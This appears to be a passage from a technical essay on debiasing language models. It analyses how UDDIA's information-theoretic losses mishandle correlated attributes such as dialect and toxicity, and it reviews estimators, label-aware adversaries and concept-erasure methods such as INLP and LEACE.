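With a target of 1% toxic text, the loss formula gives "finna" a toxicity loss of 4.6 bits and "gonna" a loss of 0.6. The debiasing loss is exactly 1 bit for both words, because each identifies a dialect with certainty and the target is equal shares of the two dialects, so it doesn't offset the difference. A model that minimised the total loss would stop writing "finna". In practice, UDDIA takes its toxicity loss from an earlier method, PPLM, scores words in context and limits the damage to fluency, so these figures illustrate the formula and do not predict the system's behaviour.

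Correcting the double count would not rescue the word. In this corpus, the probability of a toxic label given any text that bears on toxicity only through dialect is

P(toxic|x) = 0.2 + 0.6 × P(AAE|x).

When dialect is a text's only evidence about toxicity and the two are correlated, P(toxic|x) stays constant across texts only if P(AAE|x) does. Any information about dialect is then also information about toxicity, so removing all the information about toxicity means removing all the information about dialect. More generally, if the text always determines the dialect, it carries at least I(a;b) bits about toxicity, the mutual information between dialect and toxicity, whatever else it contains.

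A text generator can also lower that figure by making its AAE output as harmless as the rest of its output, which removes the correlation from its text. This requires a classifier that can distinguish harmless AAE from abuse. The Davidson corpus has so few AAE tweets labelled harmless that, with a classifier trained on it, writing less AAE may be the easiest way to reduce the loss.

### When each attribute looks fine alone

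The opposite error can occur even when the attributes are perfectly independent. Toss two fair coins, a and b, and let x record only whether they differ. This is the exclusive-or function, which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls the canonical example of synergy. Knowing x leaves each coin at even odds, so I(x;a) and I(x;b) are both zero, and so is UDDIA's sum. Yet x rules out two of the four possible outcomes. Someone who knows x and sees one coin knows the other, so the conditional term is 1 bit, and

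0 + 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

The coins satisfy the only assumption stated in Theorem 1, but the theorem's conclusion is false for them. As written, the theorem also requires the attributes to be independent given the text.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use the same structure to show a weakness in fairness tests that check one attribute at a time. They imagine a population split evenly by race and by gender, with the two independent. A classifier gives a positive result only to Black men and white women. Half of each gender and half of each race get a positive result, so a test on either attribute alone finds nothing wrong, even though Black women and white men never get one. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts that look fair but favour one party.

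Molina and Loiseau give a less extreme version, in which two of the four combinations get a positive result 75% of the time and the other two 25% of the time. For each attribute on its own, the positive rate is still exactly 50% in both groups. The joint information is about 0.19 bits, but the sum of the separate terms is again zero.

Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real datasets. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises follow-up experiments in which common debiasing methods, including reweighting and adversarial training, often met the constraint for each attribute separately but left substantial disparities between combinations of attributes.

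As a remedy, Kearns and colleagues propose subgroup fairness, which requires similar treatment across a large family of groups defined by combinations of attributes. Training becomes a game in which one algorithm improves the classifier and another searches for the subgroup the classifier treats worst. They prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods handled it well enough on a dataset with 18 protected attributes. Their measure weights each disparity by the subgroup's size, and Molina and Loiseau object that this permits very unequal treatment of small minorities.

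These results are about classifiers, but a text generator can have the same problem with race and toxicity. Suppose that half of a generator's texts are about Black people, half are about white people, and 1% are toxic. The generator meets UDDIA's target proportions for both attributes, but all of the toxic texts could be about Black people. In that case, 2% of the texts about Black people would be toxic, compared with none of the texts about white people. The mutual information between race and toxicity would be only 0.01 bits, because toxic text is so rare. To rule out such a disparity, a developer has to measure toxicity separately for each group.

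### Whole texts and single tokens

For race and toxicity, the size of the conditional term depends largely on what x is. The term cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains about either attribute once x is known, so it is zero whenever x determines one of them. A complete text often determines or nearly determines its dialect.

Many texts give no clue to their author's race. But if annotators see only the text, the author's race can affect their labels only through the text. The labeling process then makes race and the toxicity label conditionally independent given the text, and the error in the sum comes entirely from the correlation in the corpus.

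When annotators know something about the author, race can change how they label the same text, which makes race and the label dependent given that text. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators who saw a note on the author's likely race rated the same tweets as less offensive. The clearest case is the form of the n-word that Davidson and colleagues discuss. A dataset whose labels took the speaker into account would violate conditional independence more than one whose labels ignored the speaker.

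UDDIA scores individual tokens, which give much less evidence of toxicity than a full text does. "Ass" may be part of a harmless AAE phrase, as in "I saw his ass yesterday", or part of an insult in any dialect. When only the word is known, the dialect can change the probability that the finished text is toxic. The preceding words, which UDDIA's context term includes, remove some of that uncertainty, but the rest of the sentence hasn't been generated yet. The conditional term is therefore likely to matter more for a method that intervenes during generation than for one that classifies complete texts.

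### The case for assuming independence

The practical argument for assuming independence is that it takes less work. Ten attributes with two values each need only ten classifiers if treated separately, but they have 1,024 combinations. Yang and colleagues found no ready-made classifier or annotated dataset for the demographic attributes in their loss, so they built substitutes from lists of seed words. Joint labels for race and toxicity would have been even harder to obtain.

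Some methods penalise the joint information directly. *InfoFair* (2021) combines all the sensitive attributes into one vector and minimises the mutual information between that vector and a model's output. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) does much the same by counting combinations in each batch of training data. On census records with eight subgroups formed from three attributes, it brought the gaps between all pairs of subgroups within the range that fairness researchers often accept.

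Counting, though, requires large batches that represent every subgroup, as Monnier and colleagues note. Their results were weaker for non-white subgroups when the fairness criterion used only people with positive labels, who were the minority in the data. Toxicity corpora would be more difficult because AAE can be very rare. In the Founta corpus, only about one in five random batches of 100 tweets would contain an AAE tweet labelled harmless. A joint estimate from such batches could easily be worse than a sum with a known error.

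There is also an argument from the norm that the footnote mentions. Yang and colleagues do not develop it, but the loss formula makes it possible to do so. Suppose that the target is a joint distribution in which dialect and toxicity are independent, so that its probabilities are products of the separate targets. The classifier's joint estimate p(a,b|x) then has a certain divergence from that target, and averaging it over all texts gives

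L(a) + L(b) + I(a;b|x).

When the target is independence, the term −I(a;b) drops out. The correlation in the corpus is then part of what the loss should penalise, and the extra 0.28 bits in the "finna" example are no longer a counting error. Someone who wants race and toxicity to be independent can therefore justify leaving out I(a;b). The same argument does not justify leaving out I(a;b|x), because a norm about how attributes should be distributed across texts does not determine what a given text reveals about their combination. It also leaves the penalty on the harmless word unchanged.

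Finally, the error may be small. The sum can exceed the joint information by at most I(a;b), which is 0.037 bits for the Davidson corpus and 0.015 for Founta's, based on the label rates in the previous section. Molina and Loiseau found some indirect support in 1990 US census data, using a classifier trained to predict poverty. Across 12 sets of eight protected attributes, the sum of the disparities for single attributes reasonably approximated the worst disparity between combinations. However, their measure compares rates between groups and is not mutual information, and none of the attributes was toxicity.

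Weak correlation limits how much the sum can overstate what x reveals, but not how much it can understate it. The two coins are uncorrelated, yet the sum misses everything that x reveals about them. The average error for the Founta corpus is low, but the error is large for a small group. In that corpus, knowing the dialect provides about 1 bit of information for each AAE tweet and less than a thousandth of a bit for any other.

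## Estimating the missing term with auxiliary classifiers

In an appendix to the UDDIA paper, Yang and colleagues propose a remedy for attributes that are not independent. They would keep the separate losses for race and toxicity and add the conditional term I(a;b|x), estimated with the help of an extra classifier. They did not test the remedy because "the current setting is satisfactory", and there appears to be no published test of it as of late 2026.

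### The conditional term as a sum over texts

The estimate relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same values v, it is

KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a classifier gives even odds that a text is in AAE, then 90 to 10 after receiving one more piece of information. The divergence of the new estimate from the old one is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. The order matters, since swapping p and q gives 0.74 bits.

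As before, let a be race or dialect and b toxicity. The conditional term measures how much a toxicity label reveals about race to someone who has already read the text. For a single text, this means comparing the race estimate with and without the label, for each value the label could take. Averaging over labels and then over texts gives

I(a;b|x) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_b p(b|x) KL[p(a|b,x) ‖ p(a|x)].

The language model supplies p(x), and UDDIA already has classifiers for race, p(a|x), and toxicity, p(b|x). The only new part is p(a|b,x), a classifier that estimates race from a text and its toxicity label.

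The printed derivation starts from H(b|a) + H(b|x,a), but the plus should be a minus. In the "finna" example from the previous section, both entropies are 0.72 bits. Their difference is zero, which is correct, because the word reveals nothing about toxicity to someone who knows the dialect. Their sum is 1.44 bits. Minimising the sum would also lower H(b|x,a), making toxicity easier to predict from the text, when the aim is to make it harder. The formula for the total also omits I(x;a), the information about race. Both mistakes are easy to fix, and the next line of the derivation, I(x;b) − I(a;b) + I(a;b|x), is correct.

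### How UDDIA builds its classifiers

For the race classifier, Yang and colleagues wrote lists of seed words for three groups, including "Lakisha" and "Africa" for Black people, "Ellen" and "France" for white people, and "Nakamura" and "Korea" for Asian people. A language model represents each token as a vector, and principal component analysis finds the main direction of the vectors in each list. The classifier then compares a token's vector with each direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To include the context, it averages the vectors of all the tokens so far.

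A further formula turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(a|x) = exp(cos(a,x)/β) / Σ exp(cos(a′,x)/β),

where the sum runs over all the groups a′ and β controls how sharply the classifier separates them. Suppose a word's similarities to the three directions are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25. With β at 0.05, the value used for race, the first group gets a probability of 58%. The researchers searched for β between 0.01 and 0.5, and over that range the same word's probability falls from 99% to 36%. They chose settings by the size of the loss and overall performance, not by checking whether words scored at 58% really belong to the group 58% of the time. This matters more for the conditional term than for the existing losses, because the term compares two probability estimates with each other and may be small.

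The seed words also determine which sense of "race" the classifier detects. They are names, places and words such as "black" and "Asian", and include no AAE vocabulary. The classifier therefore responds mainly to mentions of a group, so a conditional term based on it could miss the dependence between dialect and toxicity entirely.

The toxicity classifier, which comes from PPLM, takes as input the average of the language model's internal representations of the text so far, so it can't give an estimate for a token on its own. The remedy would therefore require calculating every probability in the conditional term with the context included.

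### The modified procedure

With the remedy added, UDDIA would work as follows:

1. Before generating anything, train a classifier for p(a|b,x) on texts labelled for both race and toxicity.
2. At each step, take the language model's probabilities for the next token.
3. For each candidate token in its context, estimate p(a|x) and p(b|x), then estimate p(a|b,x) twice, once with the label "toxic" and once with "non-toxic".
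4. Calculate the KL divergence for each label and average the two, weighted by p(b|x).
5. Average over the candidate tokens, weighted by the probabilities from step 2, and add the result to the race and toxicity losses.
6. Adjust the model's bias terms to lower the total, then generate the token. (These are constants inside the network and have nothing to do with social bias.)

The first step is the hardest, partly because the Davidson corpus contains too little harmless AAE. More tweets of the same kind wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that researchers estimated dialect in the Davidson and Founta corpora from the words of the tweet. The whole tweet therefore determines the dialect estimate, so the toxicity label adds no information about it, and the true conditional term for whole tweets is zero. A classifier trained on these corpora could not learn how the meaning of a complete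 text depends on its speaker.

That would require annotators who know, or imagine, something about the speaker. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) collected judgements of this kind on posts containing slurs. Annotators considered the posts with no assumption about the author, and also on the supposition that the author did or did not belong to the group that had reclaimed the slur. Their answers provide labels for p(b|a,x), the toxicity of a text given its author's group, which is just as useful as p(a|b,x). The conditional term is symmetric, so it is also equal to

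Σₓ p(x) Σₐ p(a|x) KL[p(b|a,x) ‖ p(b|x)].

Something close to such a classifier already exists for groups that a text mentions. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for web text that detects references to demographic groups and then classifies how positive or negative the language is towards each one. Negative language is not the same as toxicity, but the second step could use toxicity labels instead.

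### Dropping I(a;b) as a constant

The exact expression for the joint information also contains −I(a;b), the correlation between race and toxicity. Yang and colleagues leave it out of the remedy as a constant, because UDDIA changes only the language model. But the classifiers assign race and toxicity to whatever the model writes, so the joint distribution of the attributes is

p(a,b) = Σₓ p(x) p(a,b|x),

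and it changes whenever p(x) changes. If a model stopped writing toxic text altogether, for example, I(a;b) would fall to zero. It would be constant only if something fixed the joint distribution in advance.

*Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes two methods that rely on being able to change this quantity. They debias language models that generate tables by lowering the mutual information between attributes in the output. The more flexible method can do this partly by changing how often certain values occur, which disturbs the table's other correlations less. A text generator could similarly lower I(a;b) by writing less AAE, although that would conflict with UDDIA's target of equal shares.

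Without −I(a;b), the loss is

I(x;a) + I(x;b) + I(a;b|x) = I(x;a,b) + I(a;b),

so it penalises any correlation between race and toxicity in the output, in addition to what the text reveals about them. As the previous section showed, a developer whose target is independence has a good reason to accept that.

However, the remedy then does not correct double counting. In the "finna" example, the conditional term is zero, so adding it leaves the loss at 1.28 bits, and the harmless word gets the same penalty as before. The conditional term is never negative, so adding it can never lower the total loss.

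### When the classifiers disagree

If p(a|x) and p(a|b,x) come from separate training runs, they may be inconsistent. Averaging the new classifier's estimates over the toxicity labels gives its implied estimate of race from the text alone:

m(a|x) = Σ_b p(b|x) p(a|b,x).

This should equal p(a|x). If it doesn't, the estimate of the conditional term for that text is too high by KL[m(a|x) ‖ p(a|x)].

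Suppose the new classifier gives a word a 70% probability of being AAE whether or not the text is toxic. The toxicity label makes no difference, so the term should be zero. But if the old classifier gives the same word a 50% probability, the formula returns 0.12 bits, more than three times the mutual information between dialect and toxicity in the Davidson corpus. UDDIA doesn't retrain its classifiers during generation, so the language model can reduce this part of the loss only by avoiding words on which the two classifiers disagree.

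In *CCMI*, Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan (2019) derive the same kind of excess for a general estimator of conditional mutual information and show that subtracting a second divergence removes it. For UDDIA, it would be simpler to train one classifier with an output for each combination of race and toxicity, and calculate the other probabilities from those outputs.

Another solution is to drop the old race classifier. If t(a) is the target share of each group, the race loss and the conditional term together are equal to

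Σₓ p(x) Σ_b p(b|x) KL[p(a|b,x) ‖ t(a)].

This needs only the new classifier and the toxicity classifier, so there is no separate p(a|x) to disagree with.

### A word whose toxicity depends on the speaker

Even perfect classifiers would leave a more serious problem. Half the uses of a slur that one group has reclaimed might come from members of that group and half from other people, with 10% of the members' uses being toxic and 90% of everyone else's. Members and non-members might also use an ordinary insult equally often, but it might be toxic half the time whoever says it.

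| | Reclaimed slur | Ordinary insult |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic when a group member uses it | 10% | 50% |
| Toxic when someone else uses it | 90% | 50% |
| Toxic overall | 50% | 50% |
| Race loss, with equal target shares | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Toxicity loss, with a 1% target | 2.33 bits | 2.33 bits |
| Conditional term | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

UDDIA's existing losses are the same for the reclaimed slur and the ordinary insult. But a toxic label on the slur lowers the probability that the speaker is a group member from 50% to 10%, and a harmless label raises it to 90%, so either label provides 0.53 bits of information about the speaker. The label on the insult provides none. The remedy therefore penalises the slur more heavily, and a model that minimised the loss would avoid words whose toxicity depends on who says them.

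Some developers might want that, since a general-purpose assistant doesn't belong to any of these groups and may be right to avoid a word that is acceptable only from certain speakers. But the penalty would also apply when the model is writing dialogue for a group member or helping one draft a post. In those cases it would be better to score the word using the speaker's group. With toxicity at 10%, the toxicity loss for the slur falls from 2.33 bits to 0.21.

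This kind of dependence is likely to be common, because dialect and hostility both affect which words a person writes. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) gives a medical parallel. If disease and trauma wounds each raise the risk of death, then among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease, even if disease and wounds are unrelated in the wider population. Similarly, a writer may use a swear word out of hostility or because it is casual in their dialect, so learning that they don't speak the dialect makes hostility more likely. The conditional term is therefore large for the words that fair moderation has to interpret in light of who wrote them.

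Recent systems for detecting reclaimed slurs use this dependence instead of trying to minimise it. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) first train a classifier to predict whether an author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community, then combine its internal representation with that of a hate speech model to decide whether a slur is reclaimed. They assume that community members are, on average, more likely to use certain slurs in a reclaimed way.

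*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) gets a similar estimate from a language model without training a classifier. One of its prompts tells the model to assume that the author belongs to the community that reclaimed the word, and another doesn't mention the author. This is an easy way to approximate p(b|a,x), but comparing the two prompts wouldn't isolate the effect of the author's group, because the first prompt also defines "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and tells the model that it is an expert in sociolinguistics.

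*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* warns that inferring an author's group membership from their location, profile or dialect could lead to wrong conclusions about how they are using a slur. Its annotation scheme allows for group members who use the word in a derogatory way, so even a correct inference would not determine the label.

### Measuring the average before minimising it

A developer could first check whether the conditional term is large enough to matter. The definition of conditional mutual information suggests a simple way:

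I(a;b|x) = H(a|x) − H(a|b,x).

One classifier predicts race from the text, and another predicts it from the text and the toxicity label. The difference between their average log losses on new texts, in bits, estimates the conditional term. If the label doesn't improve the predictions, there is little evidence of a dependence worth correcting.

The method that worked best for Mukherjee and colleagues is closely related. It estimates I(a;b,x) and I(a;x) separately and subtracts the second from the first. To estimate I(a;x), for example, they would shuffle the race labels so that they no longer match the texts, and train a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a pair a probability γ of being real, γ/(1−γ) estimates how much more common that pair is than it would be if race and text were independent. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over real pairs, with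 a correction from the shuffled ones, gives the mutual information.

On synthetic data with simple linear relationships, this method gave reasonable estimates even when the conditioning variable, which here would be the text, had 100 dimensions. An older nearest-neighbour method gave estimates that were far too low at 20 dimensions, and more data did not help. With non-linear relationships, the new estimates were close to the truth up to about 20 dimensions and inaccurate beyond that. The researchers also tested the new method on real protein measurements, with 853 samples and five to seven conditioning variables. It ranked a dependent pair of proteins above an independent one about 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the best earlier test. BERT, a widely used text encoder, represents a text in 768 dimensions, so these results are weak evidence that the method would work for race and toxicity.

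Mukherjee and colleagues also stress that the classifier must be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the pairs it scores at 70% should be real. They prove that, with a large enough sample, each estimate of mutual information is unlikely to be much above the true value. That guarantee doesn't apply to the difference between two estimates, which can be too high, too low or even negative.

They also prove that a linear classifier can return an estimate of zero for two strongly correlated variables. UDDIA's new classifier would have a similar limitation if it were a linear model with the toxicity label as an extra input, because a toxic label would shift the log-odds of each race by the same amount for every word. The model could not represent both the reclaimed slur, where the label is very informative about the speaker's race, and the ordinary insult, where it is uninformative.

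Newer estimators don't remove these difficulties. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) reports that no estimator is accurate in every situation. Neural estimators can be reliable when the dependence involves only a few underlying dimensions, and in synthetic tests they worked on 500-dimensional data and with as few as 256 samples. It is unknown whether the dependence between race and toxicity involves so few dimensions. The paper also provides consistency checks and confidence intervals, which would be useful here because the term may be close to zero. *NMINE* (2026) introduces another neural estimator, tested mainly on normally distributed data with one to eight dimensions.

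*HiMaCon* (2025), a robotics paper, rearranges the previous section's identity to calculate conditional mutual information from four separate estimates. For race and toxicity, this would require estimating I(x;a,b), the joint information that the correction is supposed to provide, and anyone who could estimate that reliably could minimise it directly.

### Adversaries that see the label

Another group of methods avoids estimating the conditional term by training a model against an adversary, a second network trained to predict race from the first network's internal representation of a text. The first network learns to do its task while making race hard for the adversary to predict. In the standard version, the adversary doesn't receive the task label, so training pushes towards demographic parity. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) shows how to aim for equalised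 odds instead by giving the adversary the true label as well as the prediction. The first network then only has to remove information about race that the label doesn't already provide.

If h is the representation, the quantity that a label-aware adversary pushes down is I(h;a|b). This is not the term that UDDIA leaves out, I(a;b|x), but the chain rule links it to the joint information:

I(x;a,b) = I(x;b) + I(x;a|b).

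A generator trained to reduce both terms on the right would need no separate correction for the correlation between them. But the methods tested so far change the representations inside classifiers, not the text a generator writes.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, tested such an adversary on tweets from Blodgett's collection. The task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, as labelled by an emoji that the researchers had removed from the text. They arranged the 100,000 training tweets so that 40% were happy and in AAE, 10% sad and in AAE, 10% happy and in Standard American English, and 40% sad and in Standard American English. The invented corpus in the first section has the same proportions, so sentiment and dialect again share 0.28 bits of information.

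Their adversary has one layer that is the same for every tweet and another that depends on the label. The table shows results for the fairest version of each model that lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on validation data. The fairness score is 100 minus a measure of the gap between dialects in the share of tweets classified correctly.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.3 | 61.2 |
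| Standard adversary | 68.1 | 92.9 |
| Standard adversary, larger network | 72.5 | 92.0 |
| Label added as a plain input | 67.9 | 93.7 |
| Separate adversary for each label | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| Label-aware adversary | 70.3 | 95.2 |

Most of the improvement in fairness comes from using any adversary. Giving the adversary the label adds about two points, which is less than the standard adversary's standard deviation across training runs (four points). Still, the larger network without labels was no fairer than the original, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. Adding the label as a plain input helped less than giving each label its own layer or network, perhaps because the clues to dialect differ between happy and sad tweets.

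*Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (Chi et al., 2022) reduces the same quantity, I(h;a|b), without an adversary. It trains a text encoder with two losses. One pulls together the representations of all texts with the same label, whatever group they mention. The other keeps texts that share both label and group distinguishable from one another, so the encoder can't just sort them by group. Chi et al. prove that the two losses together approximately minimise I(h;a|b), provided that the encoder gives similar representations to a text and a slightly reworded copy of it.

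Chi and colleagues tested the method on online comments labeled for toxicity. The attribute was whether a comment mentioned a race or ethnicity. Increasing the weight of the second loss narrowed the gap in error rates between groups but made the classifier less accurate. The method was more stable than adversarial training, though at some levels of accuracy an older technique that projects out information about the group did better. They note that small groups could be a problem, because the second loss requires several texts with the same label and group in each training batch.

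*An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) uses the same kind of condition in a theoretical setting. It designs representations that keep as much information about the task as possible while containing no information about the protected attribute once the task label is known. A loss built on any of these conditions treats the toxicity labels as correct, including those that annotators got wrong.

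### When the classifier has learned the correlation

An auxiliary classifier can appear to measure the dependence between race and toxicity when it has only memorised the correlation in its training data. In the "finna" corpus, 80% of toxic texts and 20% of the others are in AAE, and the true conditional term is zero. Suppose that neither race classifier uses the text. The old one gives every text a 50% probability of being AAE, and the new one gives 80% for any toxic text and 20% for any other. Both are perfectly calibrated and consistent with each other, but the formula returns 0.28 bits, which is the full mutual information I(a;b) between race and toxicity in the corpus. If a developer then subtracted I(a;b) to correct the double count, the two terms would cancel, leaving UDDIA's original sum.

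*Data AUDIT* (2023) uses a measure that could detect this. The measure was designed to find attributes that might mislead medical image classifiers. It captures how much a classifier's prediction of an attribute reveals about the true attribute once the task label is known. In the invented corpus, a race classifier that labelled every toxic text as AAE and every other text as non-AAE would be right 80% of the time, but it would score zero on this measure because its predictions depend only on toxicity.

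Bias in the toxicity classifier has the opposite effect. Suppose the classifier gives every AAE text a toxicity of 0.8 and every other text 0.2, regardless of content. The text already identifies the dialect, so adding the dialect as an input changes nothing, and the conditional term is zero. A low conditional term is not evidence that a toxicity classifier is fair, because the classifier could be wrong about every harmless AAE text and the remedy would still add nothing to the loss.

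The risk is greatest when other features reveal the protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) trained classifiers to predict a protected attribute from the rest of the data and used their accuracy to measure how strong the proxies were. Biased labels harmed fairness more when the proxies were strong. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the highest level of label bias made no significant difference. Removing the features most closely linked to the attribute can reduce the harm, but in text that would mean removing the dialect's vocabulary.

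### Errors in estimated race

The auxiliary classifiers also reproduce errors from the race labels in their training data. Researchers have studied this problem more in lending, where US firms often have to check for discrimination without knowing applicants' race. The firms estimate race from other information and compare outcomes between the estimated groups. According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), assigning people to a group when their estimated probability passes a threshold can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Toxicity researchers also use a threshold when they count tweets that score above 80% as AAE.

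*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) shows that the error in a measured disparity grows with both the proxy's error rate and the true disparity. It recommends trusting such estimates only when the proxy is accurate and the true disparity is small. Estimated dialect is a poor proxy for an author's race because the two are only weakly correlated. If classifiers treat the groups very differently, the true disparity is also too large to meet the second condition.

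A proxy's mistakes may also follow a pattern. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) concludes that the errors in estimated race are related to geography and economic circumstances, so they are not just random noise. The Blodgett model, which relies on neighbourhood data, could have similar errors. For toxicity, the swear-word errors described earlier would be worse. Suppose that dialect and toxicity are unrelated, with half the texts in AAE and half of each group toxic. If the dialect model mistook a fifth of the toxic non-AAE texts for AAE because of their swear words, 55% of the texts it counted as AAE would be toxic, compared with 44% of the rest. These errors alone would create a gap of about ten points, and an auxiliary classifier trained on the model's labels would learn that gap.

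Developers may be able to limit this error without a perfect proxy. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (2021) finds that the error depends on correlations in the data as well as on the proxy's accuracy, and that even rough knowledge of those correlations gives tighter bounds on the error. For race and toxicity, this would mean checking the dialect model's mistakes separately on toxic and harmless tweets from people who reported their own race.

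## Removing one attribute from representations when it depends on another

The adversaries in the previous section shape a network's representations during training. Other methods of concept erasure edit the vectors that a trained model produces, so that a classifier can no longer predict an attribute such as race from them. If race is correlated with toxicity, the edit can also remove or distort information about toxicity.

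### Null-space projection

An early method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), first trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the vectors. The probe's weights define a direction. INLP removes each vector's component along that direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe predicts the attribute better than chance.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that the probe can find the wrong direction even in very favourable conditions. They assumed that the task and the attribute have separate coordinates, and that the attribute's coordinates predict it perfectly. The task's coordinates then add no accuracy, but the probe may still use them. Standard training favours the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, and only the examples closest to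 the boundary determine that margin. If the task's coordinates also separate the classes for those few examples, giving weight to these coordinates widens the margin.

Removing dialect from a representation can make a toxicity classifier depend on dialect, as an example with two coordinates shows. Let d be 1 for AAE texts and −1 for others, and let t be 0.5 for toxic texts and −0.5 for harmless ones. A toxicity classifier that flags every text with a positive t ignores dialect. Suppose a correlation in the training data leads the dialect probe to put weights of 0.8 on d and 0.6 on t. Deleting the component along that direction turns t into 0.64t − 0.48d.

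| Text | t before | t after |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, AAE | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Toxic, other | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Harmless, AAE | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Harmless, other | −0.50 | 0.16 |

The same classifier now misses toxic AAE texts and flags harmless texts in other dialects. Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections cannot undo this mixing. Further projections also tend to shrink the vectors and can eventually reduce them all to zero.

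### Results as the correlation rose

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted attribute had only one value, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it and erasing it should not have changed their accuracy. The researchers then ran INLP on datasets with different correlations, measured by κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute match. With two balanced labels, κ is 0.5 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always match. In the invented corpus from the first section, κ is 0.8.

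| Data | Task | Attribute erased | Accuracy after INLP, correlated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% (chance) |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Chance |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Race, inferred from dialect | Below 60% |

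On the synthetic text, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation κ, but sooner when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, accuracy stayed above chance only when the labels were uncorrelated.

Stopping the erasure early is not a safe remedy. With κ at 0.8, accuracy on the synthetic task first dropped at the 27th iteration, where a developer might stop. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the erasure began.

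Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training. They measured how much worse each classifier did than a clean one on examples that go against the correlation. Adversarial training reduced this shortfall on MultiNLI but didn't eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on either set of tweets. Han and colleagues' adversaries greatly narrowed the gap between dialects on similar tweets, but they used a different measure of fairness, so the two results are hard to compare.

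On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy after adversarial training stopped falling at about κ rather than 50%. Even perfect erasure would have this effect if the task information survived, so the finding applies to any method that judges success by a probe. In the invented corpus, knowing only whether a text is toxic is enough to guess its dialect correctly 80% of the time. A developer who insists on 50% probe accuracy is therefore asking to remove information about toxicity.

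### Hiding dialect overall or within each label

LEACE, a method from 2023, replaced INLP's repeated projections with a single one. It calculates the covariance between the vectors and the attribute, then makes the smallest change that brings this covariance to zero. The average vector is then the same for both groups, and no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the method. But LEACE doesn't remove the conflict between hiding dialect and detecting toxicity.

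He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that when a task label and a sensitive attribute are associated, three things cannot all be true of a representation:

- No linear classifier can predict the attribute overall.
- No linear classifier can predict the attribute among examples with the same task label.
- A linear classifier can still predict the task label.

The proof uses only averages. Suppose that a linear toxicity score in the invented corpus averages 1 for toxic texts and 0 for harmless ones, in both dialects. Since 80% of AAE texts and 20% of the others are toxic, the AAE texts average 0.8 and the others 0.2. Hiding dialect overall requires these two averages to be equal. They can be equal only if toxic and harmless texts have the same average score, or if the average score within a label differs between dialects.

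If toxic and harmless texts stay one point apart in each dialect, AAE texts must score 0.6 points lower than other texts with the same label. Toxic AAE texts then average only 0.4 points above harmless texts in other dialects. He and colleagues give a formula for the resulting drop in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The formula applies when scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group. If the AUROC was 0.90 for every pairing of dialects before erasure, it drops to 0.70 for toxic AAE texts compared with harmless texts in other dialects, and to 0.77 overall.

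The covariance shows where the conflict comes from. Let h be the representation, a the dialect and b the toxicity label. Then

Cov(h,a) = (1−q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1−q)(ρ₁−ρ₀)(μ₁−μ₀).

Here q is the share of texts labelled toxic, and the subscripts 0 and 1 denote harmless and toxic texts. Within each class, c is the covariance between representation and dialect, ρ is the proportion of AAE, and μ is the average representation. The last term appears only because toxicity and dialect are correlated. In the invented corpus it is 0.15(μ₁−μ₀), which points in the direction that separates toxic texts from harmless ones.

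LEACE sets the left side to zero. If the two classes still have different averages afterwards, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. Some linear information about dialect must remain among the toxic texts, the harmless texts or both.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

He and colleagues distinguish two ways in which someone could infer the sensitive attribute. Imputation uses only the task label, so it works without the representation. Conditional leakage is what the representation reveals beyond the label. The chain rule expresses the same split in bits:

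I(h,b;a) = I(b;a) + I(h;a|b).

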